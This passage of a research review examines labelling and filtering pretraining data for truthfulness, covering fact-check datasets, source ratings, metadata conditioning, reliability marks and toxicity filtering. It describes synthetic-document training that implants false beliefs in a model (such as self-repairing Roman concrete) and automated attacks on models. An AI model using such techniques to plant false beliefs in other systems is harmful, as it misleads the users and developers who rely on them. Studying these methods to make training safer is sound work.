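Most documents mix true and false sentences, so one truth label per document is too coarse, but a sentence cut out of its document may be impossible to check. For *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues at Google (2023) collected claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, but had to discard those that made no sense alone, such as "This is the official Wendy's Facebook page." Other claims depend on time and place. "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 but false in 2023, after a third woman had held the office, and it has never been true in New Zealand. A labeller therefore has to mark single sentences, but it needs the surrounding text and the date of writing to judge them.

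The Google researchers' final dataset contained 20,871 claims in English. Fact-checkers had rated 60% of them false and 8% true. The remaining 32% received other verdicts because they were satire, outdated truths, mixtures of true and false, or attempts to mislead without lying. Fact-checkers pick claims whose truth is in doubt, so ordinary text probably contains fewer of these cases, but a labeller with only a good token and a bad one still has to give each of them one or the other.

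### Judging text by its source

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed three changes to pretraining data but did not test them experimentally. Developers could write more accurate and explanatory text, and give more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists. They could include text annotated for truthfulness. They could also attach maps, pictures, sensor readings and database entries that help settle whether a statement is true.

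The first proposal mostly means rating sources. This method takes the least work, because one rating covers everything a source publishes, but it is also the least precise. Blair's fabrications would have received the New York Times's rating, and so would every false statement that the paper quoted accurately.

Models already rate sources without being asked to. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave news articles laid out as screenshots to models that read both images and text, and changed only the outlet's name at the top of each article. One model's odds of calling the page a credible news source averaged about 550 to 1 in favour under the New York Times's name and about 100 to 1 against under the National Enquirer's. Across eight outlets, the model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores outlets for factual reporting, though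 with so few outlets the true correlation could be far lower.

They then varied the evidence too, giving each article one version with named sources and public records and a sensational one that presented the same facts with anonymous sourcing. The outlet's name counted about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence. Sensational articles still came out as credible under a respected name, while well-sourced articles under a disreputable name did not. The name also outweighed the evidence in four of the six other models they tested.

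This result looks bad for any plan to have models label text on its merits, but it depends partly on the question asked. Liao and Cao asked whether the page was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and the source's name is relevant to that. When they asked whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the same model's answers depended on the content and hardly at all on the outlet. Adding one sentence that told the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet removed 89% of the outlet's effect. A developer who wants labels for claims rather than outlets should probably ask about claims and hide the name. But hiding the name also removes real evidence, because a source's record bears on claims the labeller can't check.

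It is also unclear whose ratings to use. Liao and Cao call Media Bias/Fact Check "contested and Anglophone-centric" and decline to treat its ratings as the truth about any outlet. Bashlovkina and colleagues trusted publishers that had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which assesses them every year for non-partisanship and for openness about funding, sources and methods. They listed relying on a single certifier as a limitation and would have preferred a consensus among publishers. Both sets of ratings cover news and fact-checking organisations, but much of a pretraining corpus comes from forums, shops, manuals and personal pages that nobody has rated.

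### Judging the claims themselves

People have already annotated some text for truth. Many fact-checkers publish their verdicts in a machine-readable format, which let Google gather so many. Evans and colleagues also suggested using posts that social media users flag as false, although a flag may only mean that the user disagrees.

There are far too few careful annotations to cover a corpus. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the data for Marin, an open project to train language models. Marin started with 18.71 billion documents, and Google's collection has about one checked claim for every 900,000 of them. The collection also has more than seven claims rated false for every one rated true, so a labeller trained on it without correction could learn that any surprising claim is probably false. Marin does label its whole corpus, but for quality (five bands)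 and topic (40 categories) rather than honesty.

Software can extend the coverage by splitting a document into claims, searching for evidence on each and asking a model for a verdict. Bashlovkina and colleagues tried a simple version of this in 2023 while testing whether Google's PaLM 2 models agreed with fact-checkers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims a model accepts and the share of false claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. The smallest model scored 51% and the largest 80%. Giving a middle-sized model the titles and snippets of ten search results from before the date of the fact-check raised its score only from 72% to 74%. They suspected their search was too simple or useful pages had since vanished from the web. A current model with a proper search tool would very likely do better, but the search would still find little about most of what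 people write.

The remaining option is to let a language model judge text using what it has already learned, as Tan and colleagues did when they rewarded factual continuations. Unlike a source rating, a good judge can use context to recognize that the astronomer is quoting the myth and that the commenter is joking, and it can decline to judge a novel. But its answers depend on how the prompt is worded. When the Google researchers opened with "I saw something today that claimed that", the middle-sized PaLM 2 model rejected 44% of true claims. When they presented a false claim as fact and asked for a short article about it, the model accepted the claim 90% of the time. Text in a corpus nearly always presents its claims as facts, so a judge must be able to assess a confident paragraph without assuming it is true.

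Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to understand any important topic at least as well as the system they evaluate, which gets harder as models improve. A developer labelling a corpus for a new model has only existing models to do it with, and those learned mostly from the same web.

### What the labeller lets through

Some invented figures show how much that shared background matters. Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false, and a labeller that catches 80% of the false ones and passes 90% of the true ones. It marks 810 true claims and 20 false ones as good, so the share of falsehood in the good text is

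$$\frac{20}{810 + 20} \approx 2.4\%$$

compared with 10% in the original. These accuracies aren't far from what Google measured for its largest model in 2023, which rejected 77% of false claims and accepted 83% of true ones. With those rates, 3.0% of the good text would be false.

This assumes the labeller is equally good at spotting every falsehood. Suppose half of the false claims are popular misconceptions, which the labeller shares, so it catches only 10% of them.

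| Claims | Number | Marked good | Marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| False, ordinary mistakes | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| False, popular misconceptions | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Now 55 of the 865 good claims are false, or 6.4%. Misconceptions make up 82% of these falsehoods, up from half before labelling. A model asked for good text would make fewer random errors, and a larger share of its remaining errors would be common misconceptions. TruthfulQA tests for these misconceptions, which are the errors users are least likely to notice.

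The text marked bad is a problem too, because two thirds of it is true. The effect on the model would depend on which true claims are marked bad. A labeller that treats the myth about the Great Wall as true will tend to reject sentences that correct it, and the model would then learn to associate the bad token with accurate statements about the Great Wall.

Evans and colleagues suggest combining several AI evaluators from different developers so that their individual biases cancel out. If three independent labellers with the accuracies above decide by majority vote, they catch about 90% of ordinary falsehoods instead of 80%. But they catch fewer than 3% of the misconceptions, because at least two labellers would have to recognise the same misconception as false. The good text is then 5.8% false, hardly better than before, and nine in ten of those falsehoods are misconceptions. Evans and colleagues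 acknowledge that errors common to all the evaluators would remain, and they give humans a role in correcting them.

The assumption that a model catches only 10% of misconceptions is pessimistic for a frontier model of 2026, which can easily identify as false the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. It is more realistic for mistakes that experts share, and for the small models that a developer can afford to run over trillions of tokens.

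### What labelling costs

The cost is easy to estimate. According to a formula reproduced in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, of which 2 go to reading the token and 4 to working out how to adjust the parameters. A labeller only has to read. If it has $N_{\text{label}}$ parameters, the model in training has N, and both process the same D tokens, then

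$$\frac{\text{labelling}}{\text{training}} = \frac{2\,N_{\text{label}}\,D}{6\,N\,D} = \frac{N_{\text{label}}}{3N}$$

Labelling the corpus with a 1-billion-parameter model adds about 0.3% to the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model, and using a 30-billion-parameter judge adds 10%.

The second figure would be higher if the judge also wrote reasoning or read search results. *DataOrchestra* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning pretraining data, counts the tokens a model writes as well as those it reads. By that count, a 30-billion-parameter judge that wrote one token of reasoning for every token of text would add 20% to the compute used for training. If it instead read ten tokens of search results for every token it checked, it would add 110%, so labelling would take more compute than training the model. Developers also discard much of the text they collect, so labelling everything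 before that selection would take even more.

Real pipelines stay near the low end. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a multi-stage filter designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge added less than 1% to training compute. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026), a language model uses a written description of useful training text to clean or discard web pages. Three much smaller models, the largest with 68 million parameters, then learn to imitate it. Their decisions about what to keep match the large model's 94.6% of the time, and Liang used them to build a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens. By the formula above, running even the largest of the three over every token would add about 0.02% to the compute needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters.

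In principle, a developer could replace the description of useful text with a description of truthful text. But while a small model can recognise spam or a broken page by its form, it needs to know the right date to recognise a wrong one, and a model with 68 million parameters can store few such facts. High agreement between the small and large models would also be less reassuring, because if they disagreed mostly about surprising claims, a disagreement rate of 5.4% could include most of the cases that matter.

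One compromise is to run a small labeller over the whole corpus and send doubtful passages to a large judge. With a 1-billion-parameter labeller and a 30-billion-parameter judge that reads 5% of the text, this adds about 0.8% to the compute. The weak point is choosing which passages to send, because a small model that has learned a misconception won't flag text that repeats it.

A developer could also choose a data mixture without judging whether each document is true. Held describes how the Marin team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures of its topics and quality bands, then estimated which mixture would do best on benchmarks. A developer could include a test of truthfulness among the benchmarks to find out which kinds of text improve it. A test of honesty would be harder to use this way because it is hard to say what a base model believes.

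### Who decides what is true

Labelling every document for truth would give whoever controls the labels a lot of influence over what models believe, and so over what their users read. Evans and colleagues raise this objection against their own proposals and compare the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They worry less about an open takeover than about a gradual one, in which somebody appoints politically sympathetic judges and later judgements rely on the earlier ones, either as precedents or because the judges use AI systems that earlier judges approved. Pretraining labels could easily create the same dependence, since a model trained on this year's labels may do the labelling next year.

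One of their replies is that truthfulness standards limit only what AI systems say, not human speech or the internal thoughts of AI systems. That is a fair defence of rules for finished assistants, but it doesn't apply to pretraining, where labels are meant to shape what the model learns. They also call the possible spread of such controls to AI thought "highly concerning".

Their more useful reply concerns confidence. Informed people disagree about how minimum wages affect employment, without making obvious mistakes. Evans and colleagues would object to a flat statement that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment, but would allow the same view with a note that many people read the evidence differently. A labeller could mark sentences that express more confidence than the evidence supports, whichever side they take. This would bring the label a little closer to honesty, because it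 would favour writers who admit what they don't know. But someone would still have to assess the evidence, and a skilled propagandist can learn to add caveats. Evans and colleagues accept that caveats may not be enough to protect some users from skilled deception.

Evans and colleagues also suggest spreading the power among several evaluators, or using decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets. Having more evaluators makes it harder for anyone to control them all, but easier to capture one. In a corpus, developers could record each rater's verdict separately, with the rater's name and the date. Each verdict would then resemble one of LawZero's communication acts, and the model could learn how far to trust each rater. These records would also help when verdicts change. Evans and colleagues want verdicts to stay provisional and to follow new evidence, but a model that has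 learned from a label can't unlearn it when the rater changes their mind. Bashlovkina and colleagues mention claims about cures for COVID-19, which were much more uncertain in 2020 than a few years later. The date on a 2020 verdict would at least show that it was made early.

Defenders of labels can add that no corpus is neutral. Developers already decide what counts as good text, and models learn to treat some sources as more reliable than others even without labels, sometimes in odd ways. The main model that Liao and Cao studied treated the Daily Mail as more reliable than the Daily Mirror, the reverse of their order in Media Bias/Fact Check. A published label is easier for critics to inspect and dispute than a preference learned by a network. But this defence only works if the labels are public, because a company that kept them secret would have the power critics fear without the scrutiny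 that is supposed to justify it. Marin publishes its code and a list of its sources, and Liang has released the code and models needed to reproduce the new dataset.

A cautious developer might label only settled questions, such as the one about the Great Wall, and leave political ones unlabelled. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled if nearly everyone who investigates it thoroughly agrees on the answer. But they point out that powerful interests sometimes contest questions on which the evidence is clear, such as evolution. If developers excluded every question that anyone disputes loudly, people could keep evolution unlabelled by continuing to dispute it.

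## Do models heed labels about reliability?

Even perfect labels would be useless if they had no effect on training. A label can affect a model in two ways. It can change what the model writes, so that a model asked for reliable text produces more of it. It can also change what the model believes, so that the model learns less from text marked unreliable and gives better answers even when the prompt contains no label. Both effects can raise a test score, but the first can occur without the second.

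In the earlier example of the Great Wall, 30% of the sentences in the corpus were false, but the model gave the false answer only about 9% of the time after the good token. After the bad token, it would do so about 77% of the time. If nobody supplies a token, it averages the two according to how common each token is:

$$p(\text{visible}) = 0.69 \times 0.09 + 0.31 \times 0.77 \approx 0.30$$

When no label is present, the training objective leads a model to give each answer a probability equal to its share in the original corpus. Control tokens like those of Korbak and colleagues can therefore steer a model very well without changing its default answer. If a label does determine what a model believes, the cause must be something about how networks learn, because the objective doesn't require it.

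### Web addresses as labels

The most readily available clue to a page's reliability is its address, which web crawls already record. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and omitted it for the last 10%. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to use the address as a clue but not to write addresses. When tested without addresses, this model averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary pretraining and 50.3 for a model trained with addresses throughout.

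The 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens of text, matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. But the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens reached 37.8, so most of the gain may come from more efficient learning in general rather than from giving more weight to reliable sources.

Replacing every address with a random string gave the same average of 56.7, so the labels evidently only had to show which documents came from the same place, and didn't have to be meaningful names. Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations but didn't test which is right. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and prioritise them, which would be a way of controlling what it believes. Or it may simply organise the corpus better, without learning which groups are good.

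One experiment tested whether putting a web address at the start of the prompt could steer the model. On a set of common-sense questions, with no examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the model's writing several times less toxic.

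Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the gain from the exact recipe, perhaps because they used different data and tests. But when they mixed documents with and without web addresses throughout training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared with five worked examples in the prompt but almost vanished with none. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) similarly found that, with artificial grammars, training with labels made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. That is a drawback for an assistant, since users often ask short questions without saying what kind of source the answer should draw on.

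Fan and colleagues also exaggerated the effect of a label. If s is the score a model gives each possible next token, they used

$$s_{\text{guided}} = s_{\text{no label}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{no label}})$$

where a γ above 1 pushes the text further towards the label than the model would go by itself. With γ at 1.5 and Britannica's address, GPT-4o's average rating of passages about history rose from 5.70 to 6.73 out of 10. The same treatment raised an ordinary model's rating from 4.88 to 6.45, although that model had never trained with address labels. Much of the steering seems to draw on what any model learns about famous names.

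The samples show that steering a model's output with labels has little to do with what the model believes. A model trained with topic labels wrote, without a label, that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he was trying to become king. With a label for fashion blogs and γ at 4, it wrote that "he wore too much jewelry". Given the address of a reputable medical news site, another model matched the site's subject and tone but credited Paris with discovering insulin and X-rays, which researchers discovered in Toronto and Würzburg.

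Whether explicit quality labels help depends on how finely they are graded. Whole-number scores for educational value did not speed up training. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) made the scores at least ten times finer, and training sped up as much as it did with URLs. The whole-number scores had only three levels in this corpus, and a good-or-bad token has two. Such a token might still steer a model well, but these results give little reason to expect it to improve what the model learns.

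### Marks that change what a model learns

To find out whether a label controls what a model believes, researchers have to remove the label and test what the model learned. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. Some training texts were definitions made of a mark, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Others were questions about an alias with their answers, for example that xyz was a queen. The marks were random strings, so the model couldn't know from pretraining what they meant.

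1. In the first round of fine-tuning, definitions with one mark always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another mark never did. If the unreliable mark introduced abc as Socrates, the answers might say that abc lived in the United Kingdom.
2. In the second round, the model read definitions of new aliases under both marks, with no questions or answers about them.
3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing the marks.

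The model answered questions better when they were about aliases introduced with the reliable mark. Nothing in the second round rewarded this, and the training loss was nearly the same for both marks. The first round had changed how much the model learned from each kind of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". They found the same pattern with questions about books and films and with several other models. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps because a model can detect a wrong definition only if it has already learned facts such as where Socrates lived. A very small model trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed the effect weakly, so it doesn't depend on ordinary pretraining.

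One result is inconsistent with the others. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable marks widened, but a third mark that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one. They could not explain this. On that measure, the model had learned to discount the unreliable mark but not to give the reliable one extra weight. When they merged the two rounds, the reliable mark did best.

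They also varied how reliable the marks were. When a mark was right only half the time, the model ignored it and learned more from definitions that agreed with the answers. When a mark was right 95% of the time, the model learned more from false definitions with that mark than from true definitions with the unreliable one. A model trained on a corpus with fairly accurate labels could therefore accept the labeller's mistakes even when other evidence contradicts them.

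The explanation with the most support concerns gradients, the directions in which a training text pushes the model's parameters. If a small training step of size η follows the gradient for a definition, the loss on a question about the same alias changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{definition}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{question}}$$

The more closely the two gradients align, the more the definition helps with the question. After the first round, they aligned more closely when the definition carried the reliable mark, even for aliases that were new to the model. The model would then not need to retain the mark to answer, and a simple classifier could not identify from the model's internal activity which mark had introduced an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know what produces the alignment.

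### Notices that a document is false

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that for most claims a warning in plain English hardly works at all, though it ought to work better than a random string. The researchers chose 24 false claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with as many ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, already a finished assistant, to predict the text, as in pretraining. They trained on one claim at a time.

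Models trained on false claims without any notices about their reliability usually came to hold something much like a belief in them. A model that had read that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) used the higher temperature when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Telling trained models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense lowered belief only slightly. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the exception. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

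Slocum and colleagues then added notices to the training texts. They plotted the results as charts, which showed the following pattern.

| What they added | Belief in plausible falsehoods | Belief in claims against basic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A short notice that the document is synthetic and meant to implant a falsehood | little or no change | weaker |
| The same notice, plus a list of what is false | little or no change | weaker |
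| A notice that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | no reduction | weaker |
| A notice of falsehood in chats instead of documents | no change | weaker |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend the claim is true | much weaker on one test | none |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend the claim is true | none | none |

When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily found the notice and identified the documents as false. While training on them, it either didn't use that ability or used it and learned the claim anyway.

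The last row shows that training on a falsehood doesn't always instil it. In those chats, a system prompt stated the false claim and told the assistant to pretend it was true. When the researchers later removed the prompt, the assistant no longer asserted the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its usual, truthful character. Unlike a notice that only labels a text as false, the instruction also explains why the text makes the false claim.

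They also tested the kind of credibility that a source rating would record. Belief did not depend on whether the documents attributed the claims to real and respected people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat, but this also made the documents more generic.

Another part of their method taught models when to mention a false claim but did almost nothing to make them doubt it. Every document in their standard procedure began with a short tag, which the model read but did not have to predict. Models trained without the tag tended to bring up the claim when answering loosely related questions. Models trained with it did so much less, yet they believed the claim about as strongly when asked.

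### Why the results conflict

The random marks and the plain notices differ in several ways, so several explanations are possible. The most promising is that a model heeds a label when the label helps it predict other text. In the Pythia experiment, the reliable mark indicated which definitions would help with the questions. In the Llama experiment, the notice came before documents that all agreed with one another, and learning the claim made those documents easier to predict whether or not it was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested part of this explanation by making the marks uninformative, and the difference between the marks' effects disappeared. The arithmetic experiment of Joshi and colleagues, in which truthfulness generalised only when the corpus contained a truthful group, also supports this explanation. None of these studies tested whether Llama would heed the notices if it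 first read thousands of documents in which they reliably predicted corrections elsewhere.

Labels don't seem to work fully even when their meaning is familiar from pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran the second round on its own, replacing the random marks with "is" and "is not". Pythia learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person lived. Its pretraining data presumably contained "is not" millions of times, so an unfamiliar label can't explain the partial failure.

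Timing is a weaker explanation on present evidence. Slocum and colleagues may have introduced their notices too late, after Llama had formed its habits of learning, but the Pythia marks also arrived after pretraining, and they worked. Slocum and colleagues did try to prepare Llama by first training it on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about their technique, and it absorbed the false claims just as readily. However, that training gave it no practice in discounting marked text. The address experiments did begin at the start of pretraining, but they measured general ability and steering, not whether a model disbelieves claims from an unreliable site. A fair test would train two models from scratch on the same false claims and notices, introduce the notices early in one and late in the other, and then ask both about the claims without any notice.

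Repetition probably matters as well. A plausible false claim repeated in 40,000 documents is easily learned if nothing in the model's earlier training data contradicts it, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with all the physics in that data. This would explain why notices weakened belief only in claims that conflicted with earlier training. Repetition also matters when the sources are in the prompt and no training takes place. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information and found that their answers favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference.

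Models also misuse labels that they can read directly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two open models that a predictor had chosen a certain answer to a multiple-choice question, and how often that predictor was right. With four options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a predictor that is right a fraction r of the time should multiply the odds of its chosen answer by

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

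At 25% this equals 1, so the hint should change nothing, and at 0% it should rule out the hinted answer. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes a model that planned to treat a piece of fan fiction with caution and then used it anyway, though reasoning models did better than others when sources contradicted each other. If a model can't reliably discount a source in its context, there is little reason to expect next-token training to discount unreliable sources by itself.

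These results suggest a risk in LawZero's plan to record claims as communication acts. An ordinary network that reads 40,000 records of somebody asserting a falsehood might learn the falsehood as well as the fact that somebody asserted it. LawZero's training could prevent this, because the Predictor must also give a probability that the claim itself is true, and that probability has to help explain other records. The source would then have predictive value, in the sense used in the Pythia experiment. But the Llama results suggest that the wording of the records won't be enough without that extra training.

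For honesty, as opposed to accuracy, how labels steer a model's writing may matter more than how they affect its beliefs. A model that absorbs a labelled falsehood and repeats it is mistaken, but by Ren and colleagues' definition it isn't lying. A label for deceit is meant to let the model learn how deceivers write without writing that way itself. The evidence that labels can steer writing is much stronger than the evidence that they affect belief, though it comes from toxicity, trivia and style. Steering also requires that the label still be supplied when the model is used, or that later training make the good kind of text the default.

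## What filtering removes, and what it costs

A label helps only if a model has learned to use it. Filtering avoids that problem, because a model can't learn from a document it isn't trained on. Whether filtering works depends on how many documents contain the unwanted knowledge or behavior. The date of a minor treaty may appear on ten web pages, and a model trained on none of them won't learn it. A tendency to tell people what they want to hear appears in sales copy, polite letters and the dialogue of novels, and a filter for dishonesty would miss most of these. Success at filtering out knowledge is therefore weak evidence that filtering can remove a disposition.

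### The price of toxicity filters

Early experiments on filtering concerned toxic language. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on a web corpus after removing every document above a chosen toxicity score. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They then had each model write 25 continuations of each of a set of harmless prompts. The ordinary model wrote something toxic at least once for 44% of the prompts, and the filtered model for 17%. But the filtered model predicted text only about as well as an ordinary model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

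Much of this damage came from a very cautious threshold. The classifier scored only about 0.6% of the documents as more likely toxic than not, and the filter removed roughly 130 documents for each of those. The damage was also uneven across groups. The ordinary model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about the female actors. Their predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Of the passages from the strictly filtered model that the classifier scored as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters found that most of the passages with the highest toxicity scores from heavily detoxified models weren't toxic.

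Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern when they detoxified a trained GPT-2 model instead of filtering its corpus. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One method that steers a model away from toxic wording multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. They traced the problem to the labels, because many toxic comments attack minorities and annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic. Classifiers therefore learn to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

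A filter for deceit could make the same kind of mistake with text about deceit. If 1% of documents are deceptive, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones, the filter would remove 10.7% of the corpus, and more than nine in ten of the removed documents would be honest. They would probably include many fraud warnings, court reports and articles that debunk myths, because these share much of their vocabulary with deceptive text. Conditional training would at least keep wrongly marked documents in the corpus.

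Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, compared filters more broadly by pretraining 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Removing toxic documents made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions in most fields. These losses remained even after they fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it. Filtering for quality improved performance despite leaving less data, but it made the models more toxic, possibly because toxic documents are often well written. Books were among the most useful and most toxic sources they tested, and presumably also contain a lot of lying.

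Filtering may be less attractive to developers with more compute. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) cites findings that, with enough compute, lightly filtered pretraining data can outperform quality-filtered data.

### Why toxic text can make a model easier to correct

All these studies treated toxic text as a harm to weigh against its usefulness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed that some of it can make the finished model less toxic, provided that developers correct the model afterwards. Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A network has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its internal activity, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

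$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Suppose a developer tries to make a model less toxic by shifting its activity 10 units away from the toxicity direction. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with informal speech, for example, the shift also moves the model 8 units along the informal-speech direction. With an entanglement of 0.4, it moves the model only 4 units. Less entangled concepts are therefore easier to suppress without side effects.

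Li and colleagues first tested this with a tiny network that had 4 dimensions for 12 features, which were short repeating sequences. Even if the network spread the 12 directions out as evenly as possible, the entanglement would be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12 - 4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43$$

where N is the number of features and M the number of dimensions. In practice it averaged about 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of them. A filter that makes toxic text rare might therefore leave a model with a muddled concept of toxicity.

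They then pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing share of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture. Models trained on more 4chan data were better at identifying toxic statements, and simple classifiers detected toxicity from their internal activity slightly more accurately. General knowledge hardly changed. With the number of training tokens held equal, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, went from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%.

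To correct the models, Li and colleagues used prompts, ordinary post-training, and steering, which shifts a model's internal activity along a chosen direction as it generates text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on prompts from a test called ToxiGen, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means more damage to the model's general ability.

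| Correction | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

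Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. After any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with a much smaller increase in loss. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective, but it still worked better than on the clean model.

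The benefit was large for steering, which most developers don't use to shape a finished assistant, and small for supervised fine-tuning, which they all use. Preference training fell in between and is probably the most relevant result. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the other model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be chance.

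They also tried two older methods that write a toxicity label into the training text, much like conditional training. These scored 19.0 and 22.0 on ToxiGen, better than most of the corrections to the clean model but worse than weak steering of the 4chan model. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of labelling toxic text, because they didn't also steer the labelled models.

### From insults to lies

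Li and colleagues mention dishonest content among what developers usually leave out of a corpus, but they tested only toxicity. Part of their argument should also apply to lies. An assistant that helps with email has to recognise scams, and one that reviews its own work has to notice when a summary misleads. A model with no concept of deception could do neither, and developers couldn't steer it away from deception because there would be no clear direction to steer along. This kind of steering began as a way to reduce false statements by models.

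But a model can learn what insults have in common from their wording, and most lies have no such shared wording. If a developer added a million undisclosed fabrications to a corpus, nothing in the text would mark them as fabrications, so the model would have no reason to group them together. It might believe them, as Llama did with the false documents of Slocum and colleagues. Unlike an insult, a false sentence about the Great Wall of China can make a model wrong about the Great Wall.

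A model can learn more about deception from text that exposes a lie than from the lie alone, because such text also shows that the speaker knew the statement was false. A novel may describe what a swindler is thinking, and a court report may set the defendant's story beside the bank records. If Li and colleagues' argument carries over, it is a reason to keep stories about liars and accounts of fraud, including the lies they quote, but not a reason to keep fake reviews.

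Rewriting is another way to keep the lesson. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn harmful pages into conversations between a parent and child. Their instructions required the parent to explain each troubling idea immediately, and required every sentence to be safe out of context. The second rule would be hard to apply to lies, because a quoted lie is false out of context. A version for honesty would have to attribute the lie within the same sentence, as in "the salesman told her the car had never been in a crash, though he had repaired it himself".

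### Removing knowledge

Filtering has worked best against specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning facts related to biological weapons. The researchers flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. The strongest filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, which discarded 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents.

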